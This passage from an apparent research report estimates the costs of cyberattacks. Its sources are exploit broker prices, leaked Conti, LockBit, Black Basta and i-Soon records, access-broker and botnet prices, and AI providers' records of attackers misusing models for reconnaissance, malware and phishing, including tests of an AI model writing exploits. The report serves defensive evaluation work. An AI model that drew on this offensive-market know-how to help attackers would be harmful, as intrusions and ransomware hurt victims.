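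Investigators could measure effort more closely by counting active hours. An intruder who logs in 40 times during a 122-day stay, for two hours each time, is active for 80 hours, or less than 3% of the elapsed time. Mandiant already records when a group first operates by hand. If it also published the hours of hands-on activity in each phase, evaluators could at least compare the phases after first access. Those figures would still miss the hours attackers spend on their own computers, reading stolen data and preparing their next steps.

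## Exploit prices and development times

A victim's logs don't record the time attackers spend working on their own computers, but some of that work has a market price. Governments, brokers and software companies pay people who find flaws or write exploits, and some of those payments are public. They range from a few hundred dollars to several million, mainly because the buyers are paying for different things.

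### Bugs, exploits, chains and access

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes four things whose price can be called "the price of a bug". A defect is a flaw in code or hardware. An exploit primitive is a tested way to use the defect to gain some control over the machine. A chain combines several primitives into a complete attack, such as one that starts with a text message and ends with full control of a phone. Access is the target's data, messages or logged-in session, which is what the final customer wants.

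Bug bounties mostly pay for defects, because the buyer is usually the software's maker, who wants to fix the flaw and doesn't need a polished exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), gives average payments of roughly $300 and $650 on two bounty platforms. A complete exploit chain earns far more. Google's record bounty, paid in 2022, was $605,000 for an Android chain of five bugs, according to ForkLog.

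Brokers also pay for secrecy, because their customers can use an exploit only until somebody fixes the flaw. The security company TrendAI runs a programme that buys flaws and reports them to vendors, and it compares this market with the brokers' in *Edge Under Siege* (2026). Prizes for taking over a phone at its hacking contests are $150,000 to $250,000, while the broker Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million. TrendAI says researchers accept less money in return for public credit and a guarantee that the vendor will get the chance to fix the flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that the goods also differ, because bounty programmes often want only information about a flaw, while government buyers want an exploit that works reliably.

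Government contracts may pay for labour and upkeep. Carahsoft, which resells technology to US agencies, lists a subscription from the research company Exodus that guarantees at least four "capabilities" a year, which Exodus maintains and continuously tests. One tier buys up to 200 hours of research, whether or not it produces an exploit.

Other customers pay per target. The Israeli spyware company NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten phones, according to a leaked 2016 price list. The first ten phones therefore cost $115,000 each. A further hundred cost $800,000, or $8,000 each, because NSO could use the same exploits against all of them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that AI agents helped to produce, reproduces the price list.

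### Advertised offers and completed sales

Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, buys exploits and resells them to institutions. TrendAI collected Crowdfense's offers from the company's public price list in early 2026.

| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain needing no action by the user | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, full chain needing no action by the user | $5 million |
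| Chrome browser on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
| Windows, full chain needing no action by the user | $1 million |
| Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint server | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

When Crowdfense launched the programme in 2024, its highest offer was $9 million for a chain of phone exploits that an attacker can deliver by text or multimedia message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

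Operation Zero, a Russian broker, announced even larger sums. In September 2023 it raised its offer for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, SecurityWeek reported. In March 2025 it offered up to $500,000 for a Telegram exploit that needs one click from the user, $1.5 million for one that needs no clicks and $4 million for a full chain. According to SecurityWeek, the price depends on the exploit's limitations. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

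All these figures are advertised maximums, but court papers show what Operation Zero paid in one set of deals. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. His contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, in the newsletter Zero Day, gives three of the prices as $240,000, $2 million and $500,000. For the $500,000 item, Williams was to get $300,000 at once and the rest in two monthly instalments.

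The $1.3 million for Williams's eight components can't be usefully compared with the $20 million offer, because the offer was for a complete phone chain and nobody has said publicly what his components attacked. Ellis and the price compilation both make this comparison, dividing the $1.3 million by eight to get about $162,000 per exploit, and the compilation calls the resulting 124-fold gap the most important fact in the market. Williams also hadn't yet collected most of the contracts' full value, which works out to $500,000 per item. And a thief can profit at a price that would ruin the company that did the research. Williams himself told the FBI that just two of the items were worth about $35 million.

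Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, are better evidence of ordinary prices. According to the compilation, the company paid $39,000 to $45,000 each for three Flash exploits that the seller could also sell to others. It bought exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000, and to a Windows exploit for $95,000, down from $150,000. These sales are more than ten years old, and exploits for the same products would probably sell for different prices now.

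The same exploit can draw different offers. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux exploit to a US agency for $50,000. According to the compilation, he also had an offer of $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and one of $10,000 from another agency.

### How long exploits took to write, and how long they lasted

Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits from a group of researchers they call BUSBY, some of whom had worked for governments. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016. The group had already removed another 20 to 30 because they were too sensitive.

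For the 159 exploits with usable dates, the median development time was 22 days. The quickest took one day and the slowest 955. Researchers finished 71% within a month, and only 10% took more than 90 days. Development time starts when a researcher judges a flaw worth exploiting, so it excludes the search for the flaw. It is also measured in calendar time, so it can include months when the developer was working on something else.

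Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once an outsider had made its flaw public. About 40% had died by March 2016. Because so many were still alive, they estimated the average lifespan with a model that assumes a constant risk of death, which gave 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

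The study's best-known figure is that outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in a year. That is hard to square with the lifespan. If the risk is constant and the average life is 6.9 years, the share that dies each year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13%

The two rates differ partly because 5.76% is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, and because the two calculations used different subsets of the exploits. The higher rate is close to one that Ellis cites from Herr, Schneier and Morris, also from 2017. They found that others had independently rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in a set of public records. An evaluator who needs a rate for the years before AI could reasonably use 13% and treat 6% as the low end.

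### Why a few weeks of work can sell for so much

Ablon and Bogart also estimated the labour cost of an exploit. They assumed a salary of $150,000, overheads of 40% and 261 working days a year. Interviews suggested that finding a usable flaw took about a month, or 21.45 working days, and the median exploit then took another 15.73:

(150,000 × 1.4 / 261) × (21.45 + 15.73) ≈ $29,900

Most exploits that governments bought at the time cost $50,000 to $100,000, and some cost as much as $300,000. Part of the gap comes from the assumed wage. At the $2,000 a day that Google used in its survey, the same 37 days cost about $74,000, within the normal price range.

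The estimate leaves out failed searches, which account for more of the gap between labour cost and price. If only one month-long search in four turns up a usable flaw, the labour cost rises from $29,900 to about $82,000 even at the lower wage. Sellers also have to pay for test equipment and for copies of the products they attack.

Making an exploit reliable takes further work. Some developers list every version and configuration of a target and test the exploit about a thousand times on each. Reliability is much harder to achieve when an attack chains many components together. In a 2019 talk that Ellis cites, Mark Dowd, a co-founder of a company that L3Harris bought in 2018, showed that a full iPhone attack needed about five components in 2015 and about ten by 2019. If each component works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five works 77% of the time and a chain of ten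 works 60% of the time.

Longer chains are also more expensive to maintain. If every component has a 13% chance of failing in a year, a chain of ten has about a 25% chance of lasting the year. Williams's contracts promised him extra money for updates, such as a version that still worked after a vendor patched the flaw. Ellis estimates that, for the best-protected targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months.

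Exploit prices also reflect exclusivity and scarcity. In 2024, a seller on a criminal forum advertised an exploit for Fortinet devices at about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive rights, according to the compilation. A buyer in a hurry has little room to bargain. In 2016, during a public dispute with Apple, the FBI paid $900,000 for a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone.

### Using a price as a weight on weaponization

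It is tempting to use these prices directly as the cost of weaponization. But sensible attackers take the cheapest route available to them:

cost of weaponization = min(price of an exploit, cost of building one, cost of a substitute)

The market price is only an upper limit on what an exploit costs a group that could build it for less. If the other six phases of an intrusion cost $100,000 altogether, weaponization's share of the total depends almost entirely on how the attackers get in.

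| Way in | Cost of weaponization | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an iPhone chain | $5 million | 98% |
| Buy an exploit for a network device | $100,000 | 50% |
| Build an exploit in 37 working days, at $2,000 a day | $74,000 | 43% |
| Use a stolen password | $0 | 0% |

The password may also have cost the attackers something, but that cost counts as part of reconnaissance or delivery, or of any fee they paid an initial access broker.

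The last row describes many real intrusions. Ellis cites Mandiant's figures for 2024, in which intruders used exploits in 33% of cases and stolen passwords in 16%. Many of those exploits were for known flaws, and such exploits cost little or nothing when someone has already published working code. Many victims are slow to patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. An attacker willing to target any of the other 68% has no reason to pay for a zero-day.

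TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and routers are underpriced, since one exploit can give access to hundreds of networks. They may instead be cheap because these devices have many flaws. Spies who want to enter a company's network can pay $100,000 for a firewall exploit instead of millions for a chain of phone exploits, so the phone price overstates the cost of that kind of attack.

A broker's offer is the price it pays for an exploit. Its customers may pay more because of the broker's margin, or less if the broker sells the same exploit several times. Some attackers can't buy from the broker Crowdfense at any price, because it sells only to selected institutions. For a criminal group that can't write exploits, the relevant cost may be that of recruiting someone who can.

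### What AI changed in 2026

AI models can now do much of the work that Ablon and Bogart priced. The results below measure different tasks, and most leave out part of the cost.

| Task | Result | Are failed runs included? | Is human checking included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws in the OpenBSD operating system | About $20,000 for the whole search | Yes | Apparently not |
| Writing exploits for known Firefox crashes | Success in 181 of 250 attempts | Yes, in the success rate | No cost given |
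| Writing an exploit for a known Linux flaw | Under $2,000 | Unclear | No |
| Reproducing published flaws | 51% success at $2.77 per flaw | Unclear | Unclear |

The first three results come from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a working Firefox exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. With five attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded 72.4% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Every attempt started from a known crash, and the testers had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally confines hostile code. A real attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox, so the test shows that the model can produce one part of an exploit chain, which is worth much less than a complete chain.

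The model can also chain primitives into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who tested it for Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was among the things that concerned them most.

The cost of a finding in the OpenBSD search depends heavily on whether failed runs are counted. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but the whole campaign cost about $20,000, VentureBeat reported. It took about a thousand runs, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. The campaign also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost about $500 on average. Under Ablon and Bogart's assumptions, $20,000 pays for one person to search for a little over a month, which would typically turn up a single usable flaw.

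The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because a finding may not be exploitable and somebody has to check it. The title of Help Net Security's article suggests that people had not checked most of the bugs that Mythos Preview found. The burden of checking depends on the error rate. FirmAgent, a research system that Ellis describes, found 140 unknown flaws in the software of internet-connected devices, and 91% of its reports were correct. At that rate, only about one report in eleven would waste a checker's time. An attacker can also skip much of the checking by going straight to an exploit, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

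For the Linux exploit, Help Net Security gives only the cost of running the model, which finished in less than a day. Ablon and Bogart's median development time of 15.73 working days would cost about $12,700 at their wage, roughly six times as much as running the model. At Google's wage, it would cost roughly sixteen times as much. Because this is a single success, it doesn't show what an average exploit costs.

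CVE-Genie, the system that reproduces published flaws, is the cheapest of all, but it starts with the most information. If its $2.77 cost is an average over every flaw it tried, each success cost about $5.40. This low cost makes little difference to the market for zero-days. It could matter more to criminals who attack companies that are slow to patch, because they can start using a newly published flaw without waiting for someone to publish an exploit.

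### Whether prices will fall

Cheaper discovery should increase the supply of exploits and push prices down. It also gives defenders and rival attackers a better chance of finding the same flaw, which makes each exploit less valuable. Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, discusses this second effect in her essay *Introducing the Half-Day* (August 2026). She uses "half-day" for an exploit that is still secret but attacks software that AI models are searching heavily. Its owner has to assume that somebody else will find the flaw soon. For a short time it is as useful as any other zero-day, so producing and using it quickly matters more than craftsmanship.

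Something similar happened before AI, when researchers learned that Stuxnet had used flaws in the way Windows handles fonts. According to Ablon and Bogart, so many researchers then looked for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole class. Some exploit developers stopped working on font exploits because any new flaw would probably not stay secret for long.

But d'Antoine gives no measurements of how long exploits now last. Her main evidence is a steep rise in the number of publicly reported flaws, which she acknowledges doesn't correspond exactly to the number of useful exploits. She also cites Apple's decision to pause its bug bounty programme as a sign that defenders are struggling to keep up. If defenders can't patch the flaws they already know about, some exploits will keep working long after they are no longer secret.

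A shorter life makes an exploit much less attractive to stockpile but hardly affects its value for a quick operation. Suppose that the average life falls from 6.9 years to one. An exploit bought for a two-week operation would still have a 96% chance of remaining secret throughout, but one that a government wants to keep in reserve for a year would have only a 37% chance, down from about 87%.

Sellers may not mind. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its exploits to die after about 18 months, so that customers would come back for more. A customer who needs continuous access would have to replace the exploit every time it died, at an average yearly cost of

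price of an exploit / average life in years

An exploit that costs $100,000 and lasts 6.9 years costs the customer about $14,500 a year. If AI cuts the price to $10,000 but also cuts the exploit's life to one year, the customer pays $10,000 a year, so a 90% fall in price reduces the annual cost of access by only 31%.

Demand may grow too. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled labour and the work of developing exploits limit the number of attacks, since there are already more vulnerable companies than attackers can handle. If so, cheaper exploits will lead partly to more attacks, and total spending on exploits could rise even as the price of each one falls.

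Prices will most likely diverge. Single exploits for software that many people search for flaws should get cheaper, while reliable phone exploit chains with guaranteed upkeep should keep their value while few teams can supply them. The market had already split in this way before the latest models. Ellis notes that the broker Zerodium once cut its offer for one-click iPhone exploits from $1.5 million to $1 million because it had too many, while other brokers raised their top offers to two or three times the 2019 level. Crowdfense's price list in early 2026 showed no general fall, but brokers can leave an advertised maximum unchanged long after they have stopped paying it. Prices from completed sales in 2026 would show whether prices have diverged, but they usually become public only years later, through a leak or a prosecution.

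## Attackers' own records and the costs of spies, ransomware groups and hacktivists

Some leaks and prosecutions reveal how attackers run a whole business, including whom they pay and how much. Chat logs, payrolls and contract lists are direct evidence of spending because the attackers wrote them to manage their work. These records are rare and usually become public only when somebody turns against the group or breaks into its systems. In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher published the internal chats of the ransomware group Conti in response to Russia's invasion. In May 2025, a hacker published the management database of another ransomware group, LockBit.

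### What the records leave out

Even a complete payroll omits people who work without a wage. Many ransomware groups supply software to affiliates, who break into the victims' networks and keep most of each ransom. The affiliates' hours, including those spent on victims who never pay, appear in no accounts.

Help from a government can be just as hard to see. In May 2017 a Chinese police officer gave the hacking contractor i-Soon the administrator's username and password for a New York news website, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of eight i-Soon staff and two police officers, which became public in March 2025. i-Soon paid nothing for a password that another attacker might have spent weeks trying to get.

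Contracts and invoices mostly cover attacks that worked. In indictments, prosecutors also describe some that failed, such as i-Soon's phishing emails to more than a hundred accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 2017. But prosecutors choose examples that help prove a crime, so indictments can't be used to estimate how often attacks fail.

### Conti's payroll

In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used the Conti chats to work out what 666 Bitcoin addresses were for. They read the ten messages before and after each mention of an address, then added up the payments it had received. Conti's recorded expenses came to $31.2 million, of which $21.9 million (70%) was salaries. A further $5.4 million went to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements, and only $3.8 million was purely reimbursement for tools and services.

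One manager, known as mango, sent the group's leader a monthly budget for his part of the organization. The last column shows each team's budget divided by its headcount.

| Team | People | Monthly salaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
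| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Conti's average wage is about $21,700 a year, one twenty-third of the salary that Google used in its survey, so purchases would make up a larger share of the total cost at Conti's wages.

The budget can't be converted into cost shares for the seven phases. The intelligence team, which presumably worked on reconnaissance, received 6% of the money, but two-thirds went to a "main team" with no description of its work. Most of the people who broke into networks were probably paid from someone else's budget, because mango mainly oversaw development and infrastructure.

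Conti's biggest expense may have been paying its affiliates. Where Gray and colleagues could see how a ransom was divided, Conti kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%. If affiliates received 80% of the $77.9 million in income the researchers traced to Conti, they got about $62 million, twice the group's recorded expenses. The remaining $16 million would have covered only half of those expenses, so either Conti often kept more than 20% or the tracing missed a lot of income. The company Chainalysis put Conti's proceeds at $180 million in 2021 alone, which suggests that the tracing missed a lot.

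An affiliate's commission is also a poor measure of the cost of breaking in, because it has to compensate for the risk of arrest and for attacks that earned nothing.

### Black Basta's offices and LockBit's unpaid ransoms

Black Basta spent money on controlling its staff. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 200,000 of the group's messages from September 2023 to September 2024. Members lived and worked in the same office and had little contact with outsiders, apparently to prevent leaks. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* describes a leader, Tramp, who visited two offices in person, developed ways to get into victims' networks, joined attacks and handled negotiations, so an analyst would have to guess how to divide Tramp's time among the phases.

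The group used specialists for malware development, initial access, penetration testing and hiding malware from antivirus software, according to *Black Basta exposed* (2025). It also used call services, and members looked up victims in the business database ZoomInfo to decide how much to demand. SecurityWeek notes that some analysts describe the group as a well-run business and others as a gang full of internal conflict. The chats support both descriptions, since they contain strict orders and quarrels.

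LockBit's database is more useful for estimating how often attacks fail. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports 208 negotiation chats, many of which the victim never answered. Only 19 of the Bitcoin addresses in the chats had received any money. If each chat was a separate victim and each funded address a separate ransom, about one victim in eleven paid. The true rate may be higher, because some affiliates offered a discount of around 20% for payment in Monero, which is harder to trace.

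The 19 addresses received 6.77 bitcoins in all, worth about $706,000 at the exchange rate in the study, an average of $37,000 per address. Conti's ransoms were far larger. Gray and colleagues found 41 likely Conti payment addresses that had received $57.4 million, an average of $1.4 million each.

### What access to a network costs

Affiliates can skip the first phases of an intrusion by buying access from an initial access broker. The most clearly described recent price data come from Rapid7 and cover three named forums from July to December 2024. The average asking price was just over $2,700, and 39% of the offers were between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* puts most 2024 offers on four forums between $500 and $3,000, but warns that these forums don't represent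 the whole market.

The 2024 figures are a better guide to what most attackers pay than the average asking price for access a year later, which Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) puts at $113,275. That is an apparent forty-fold rise, but Rapid7 had changed the forums it covered, and DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* attributes the jump to a few huge listings, mostly on one of those forums, DarkForums. Typical access still cost hundreds to a few thousand dollars. If 99 sellers ask for $2,000 and one asks for $11 million, the average is about $112,000, although almost every buyer could still pay $2,000.

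Brokers start with much cheaper material. In the dataset in *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), the median asking price was $5 for access to an infected device and $7 for an online account. Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder* describes brokers searching huge collections of stolen logins for ones that open a company's remote-access systems. Since $2,700 would buy access to 540 infected devices at $5 each, most of a broker's price probably pays for finding and checking the few useful logins.

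The same $2,700 is about six weeks' pay for an average member of mango's teams, but less than a day and a half of work at Google's rate of $2,000 a day. The evaluator's choice of wages can therefore affect whether purchased access counts as a bottleneck.

How much the price of access matters also depends on the size of the ransom. At LockBit's apparent success rate, an affiliate would have to buy access to eleven networks for each ransom, for about $29,700 in total. The affiliate's 80% share of LockBit's average ransom is also about $29,700, so buying access at the average price would leave no profit. With Conti's average ransom, the same purchases would take less than 3% of the affiliate's share. A LockBit affiliate could still make money by paying $500 to $1,000 for access or by stealing logins without a broker. Cheaper access would therefore matter far more to that affiliate than to one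 whose victims paid ransoms as large as Conti's.

Public prices may also become less representative. *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) reports that visible listings declined between early 2025 and early 2026. Mandiant found private deals between brokers and ransomware groups, which may explain the decline because such deals never appear on a forum.

### i-Soon's prices for espionage

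The best record of state espionage comes from i-Soon, a company that worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's police and intelligence services. Someone published more than 570 of its files in February 2024. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series by Germany's domestic intelligence service, describes hacking teams of more than 70 people and low, stagnant wages. According to the indictment, the company earned tens of millions of dollars in 2021.

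The prices below come from the indictment, The Record, the Star Tribune and BfV.

| What the client bought | Price |
|---|---|
| Contents of one email inbox | $10,000 to $75,000 |
| Data from Vietnam's economy ministry | $55,000 |
| Access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police | Under $15,000 |
| Software for hacking accounts on X and running disinformation campaigns | $100,000 |
| Personal information behind social media accounts | $278,000 |
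| Other hacking and analysis tools | About €3,500 to €103,000 |

Unless i-Soon was selling at a loss, its price per inbox is an upper limit on the average cost of breaking into one, because the price also has to cover failed attempts, sales staff and profit. It does not include analysis of the stolen data, which i-Soon charged for separately. An extra inbox can cost far less than the average. Around 2022, i-Soon compromised one email server at an American religious organization and got access to about 200 addresses. At $10,000 each, they would have sold for $2 million, but most of the work was probably in breaking into the server.

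The indictment quotes i-Soon's claim to have a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* found no evidence that the company could develop exploits itself. I-Soon's staff relied mainly on phishing. They discussed getting flaws from a Chinese hacking contest through the government, but they expected to receive only demonstrations, so they planned to wait for somebody else to write reliable exploits.

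This differs greatly from the average in Google's survey, where weaponization was the largest cost. i-Soon could attack governments around the world without paying for much weaponization, because phishing was often enough and the state could supply some of the rest. HarfangLab also cautions that sales documents may exaggerate. It thinks the software for X could do little beyond monitoring and phishing selected accounts, so the $100,000 price is weak evidence of what such a capability costs.

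### Estonia and the price of disruption

Hacktivists attack for a political cause and usually want people to notice. In April 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, Russian "patriots" began an online protest. For several weeks they flooded Estonian websites with traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and knocked out the sites of parliament, most ministries, two big banks and three news organizations.

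Malone estimated the cost from botnet rental prices. In 2006 a botnet of 10,000 computers cost about $500 a day. He assumed that the 12 largest recorded attacks each needed one for a day, that 22 medium attacks needed half as many computers and that 52 smaller ones needed a quarter:

12 × $500 + 22 × $250 + 52 × $125 = $18,000

These attacks took place between May 3 and 11. The campaign lasted about four weeks, so Malone multiplied the total by four to get $72,000.

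That figure is probably too high for the botnet rentals. The largest attacks came between May 9 and 11, within the period Malone multiplied, and the same botnet may have carried out many of them. Renting one botnet of 10,000 computers for all 28 days would have cost $14,000. But Malone excluded the hours people spent defacing websites, and some participants may have given their time or computers for free.

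Attacks of this kind are still for sale. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, lists prices starting at $20, although a month-long campaign against a country would cost much more.

Flooding a website requires no exploit and no lasting access to the victim's network. The rental price of a botnet includes a share of what its owner spent infecting the computers. Discovery does hacktivists little harm, because they have no hidden access to lose and an attack that nobody noticed would have failed as a protest. They may still want to hide their names to avoid arrest.

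Governments sometimes want to knock a website offline too. In December 2016, i-Soon flooded a New York newspaper's website with traffic on a police officer's orders. An operation's goal can therefore be a better guide to its costs than the attacker's identity.

### Three cost profiles

The table describes contractors like i-Soon, ransomware groups with affiliates, and hacktivists who flood websites with traffic. The entries are judgements based on the records above, and each confidence rating applies to its whole row.

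| Attacker and phases | Dominant cost | Scarce resource | Tolerance for detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spies:** reconnaissance, weaponization | Labour and tools | Reliable exploits | High, as most work is out of the victim's sight | Medium |
| **Spies:** delivery, exploitation | Phishing | Qualified staff | Moderate, as they can try another person | Medium |
| **Spies:** installation to actions on objectives | Keeping access to email | Access that lasts | Low | Low |
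| **Spies:** outside the kill chain | Sorting and selling data | Analysts and interested clients | Low, as exposure harms the client too | Medium |
| **Ransomware:** reconnaissance, weaponization | Salaries | Trustworthy developers | High, as most work is out of the victim's sight | Medium |
| **Ransomware:** delivery, exploitation | Access fees or affiliates' time | Access to victims who can pay | Moderate, as they can buy other access | Medium |
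| **Ransomware:** installation to actions on objectives | Affiliates' share of the ransom | Skilled intruders | Low until the ransom note, then high | Medium |
| **Ransomware:** outside the kill chain | Management, negotiation and laundering | Victims who pay | Low for members' identities | Medium |
| **Hacktivists:** reconnaissance to exploitation | Very little | Probably none | High | Low |
| **Hacktivists:** installation to actions on objectives | Botnet rental | Computers to send traffic | High | Medium |
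| **Hacktivists:** outside the kill chain | Publicity | Public attention | High for the attack, low for names | Low |

An average of the cost profiles for spies, ransomware groups and hacktivists wouldn't fit any of the three. If handling stolen data took 40% of a spy's budget, 10% of a ransomware group's and none of a hacktivist's, the average would be about 17%, which is less than half of the spy's share and far too high for the other two. Mandiant's dwell times are also far longer for espionage than for ransomware, which is another reason to keep the profiles separate.

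The categories are also broad. A government team preparing sabotage like Stuxnet would spend far more on reconnaissance than i-Soon did. LockBit labelled 62 of its 75 users "newbie" and charged $777 to join a programme for beginners, whereas Conti had dozens of salaried specialists.

### Constraints outside the kill chain

*Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of spam, followed the business from the advertisement in an email to the payment for the goods, and found that a few banks processed most of the payments. Spammers could replace a blocked website quickly but had more trouble finding a new bank. Researchers who measured only the attack, by counting emails or websites, would have missed this bottleneck.

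In seven of eleven cases that followed one pattern, Castaño and colleagues traced LockBit ransom payments to just two addresses, each belonging to a cryptocurrency exchange. Each address had received more than 200,000 bitcoins, almost all of it unrelated to these ransoms. Police could look for the money at these exchanges, but the finding doesn't show that LockBit would struggle to find another one. Gray and colleagues found that two sources supplied over 90% of the ransom money they traced to Conti and its predecessor, but these sources were where victims or their negotiators got their bitcoins, so the finding is little help in working out how the criminals cashed out.

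Laundering doesn't seem expensive either, as SOCRadar puts the fee at about 2% of the amount. The shortage of paying victims is a more likely constraint. If LockBit's affiliates could have persuaded two victims in eleven to pay instead of one, they would have doubled their income without breaking into any more networks. They were already trying to do this by searching stolen files for insurance contracts and bank statements to work out how much a victim could afford.

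The evidence that management is the main constraint is weaker. Gray and colleagues conclude that managers were Conti's most important members, partly because they had the most connections in the chats. Managers write to many people in any organization, so their connections don't prove they were hard to replace. Recruitment was clearly difficult, though. Conti advertised on ordinary job sites, and some workers didn't know what their employer did.

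i-Soon probably found it harder to use and sell stolen data than to get it. HarfangLab infers this from the company's products, most of which help analysts search and sort stolen material, and the chats support it. Staff offered clients a sample of data about NATO's secretary general, but the clients weren't interested. Making phishing cheaper would have left i-Soon with even more data it could not sell.

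An evaluator could test sub-capabilities that don't fit neatly into the seven phases, such as negotiating a ransom or finding the valuable messages in a stolen inbox. To weight those tests, researchers would need to follow the same intrusions from the purchase of access to the final payment, including the ones that earned nothing. Castaño and colleagues come closest, because they connect negotiations to payments and payments to exchanges, but LockBit's database doesn't record the hours worked by the affiliates who broke in.

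## Records of attackers using AI

When attackers use a commercial AI model, the company that runs it can see some of the work that victims' logs and criminals' accounts leave out. Google and Anthropic have published findings from their records. The findings show which tasks attackers give to a model, but seldom how much time or money this saves.

### Google's 12,000 attempts

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on a catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's threat intelligence staff. The staff studied how hacking groups they already knew, from more than 20 countries, used Google's Gemini models, so the catalogue leaves out groups Google had not identified and attackers' use of other companies' models.

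The table gives some of the examples that Rodriguez and colleagues list for each phase.

| Phase | What attackers wanted from the model |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Research on published vulnerabilities, a target's infrastructure and its staff |
| Weaponization | Encryption for existing malware, malicious scripts, fake company profiles |
| Delivery and exploitation | More persuasive fraudulent emails, help with breaking into routers |
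| Installation | Help with installing an Outlook plug-in unnoticed |
| Command and control | Code to read a computer's logs remotely, commands for managing Active Directory |
| Actions on objectives | Finding sensitive documents in large collections, copying data from hacked Gmail accounts |

The division into phases is rough. Reverse-engineering security software, for example, appears under both reconnaissance and exploitation. The requests also differ greatly in value. One request under command and control concerns a character-encoding problem in a file-sharing tool, which a web search might have solved in minutes. Because the requests are attempts, they don't show whether the model's answers were useful.

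Rodriguez and colleagues used the records to help choose seven types of attack to study:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

The researchers also consulted Mandiant's investigations and a public database of major incidents. They chose seven attack types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The AI records mattered mainly for the last criterion, so the seven types are not a ranking of what attackers use AI for most. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type and picked 50 test challenges to match.

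### Why counts are not costs

The total time that AI saves on a task is

time saved = number of uses × average time saved per use

Misuse records at best give the number of times attackers used AI for each task. A task may have a high count because it is expensive, because it is easy to delegate, like translating an email, or because the AI provider can recognise it more easily. A request for ransomware, for example, looks more suspicious than a request for a routine network command.

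Some tasks involve a lot of repetition. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Counting prompts would make this one project look like thousands of separate uses.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers mostly use AI for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. A hypothetical month of one group's work illustrates how the most common use of AI can save the least.

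| Use | Times | Time saved per use | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 200 | 6 minutes | 20 hours |
| Researching a target | 20 | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Developing an exploit | 1 | 15 eight-hour days | 120 hours |

Troubleshooting makes up 90% of the uses but 11% of the hours saved. The exploit accounts for 67% of the hours saved, though it makes up less than 0.5% of the uses. An evaluator who weighted these tasks by frequency would wrongly rank troubleshooting above the exploit.

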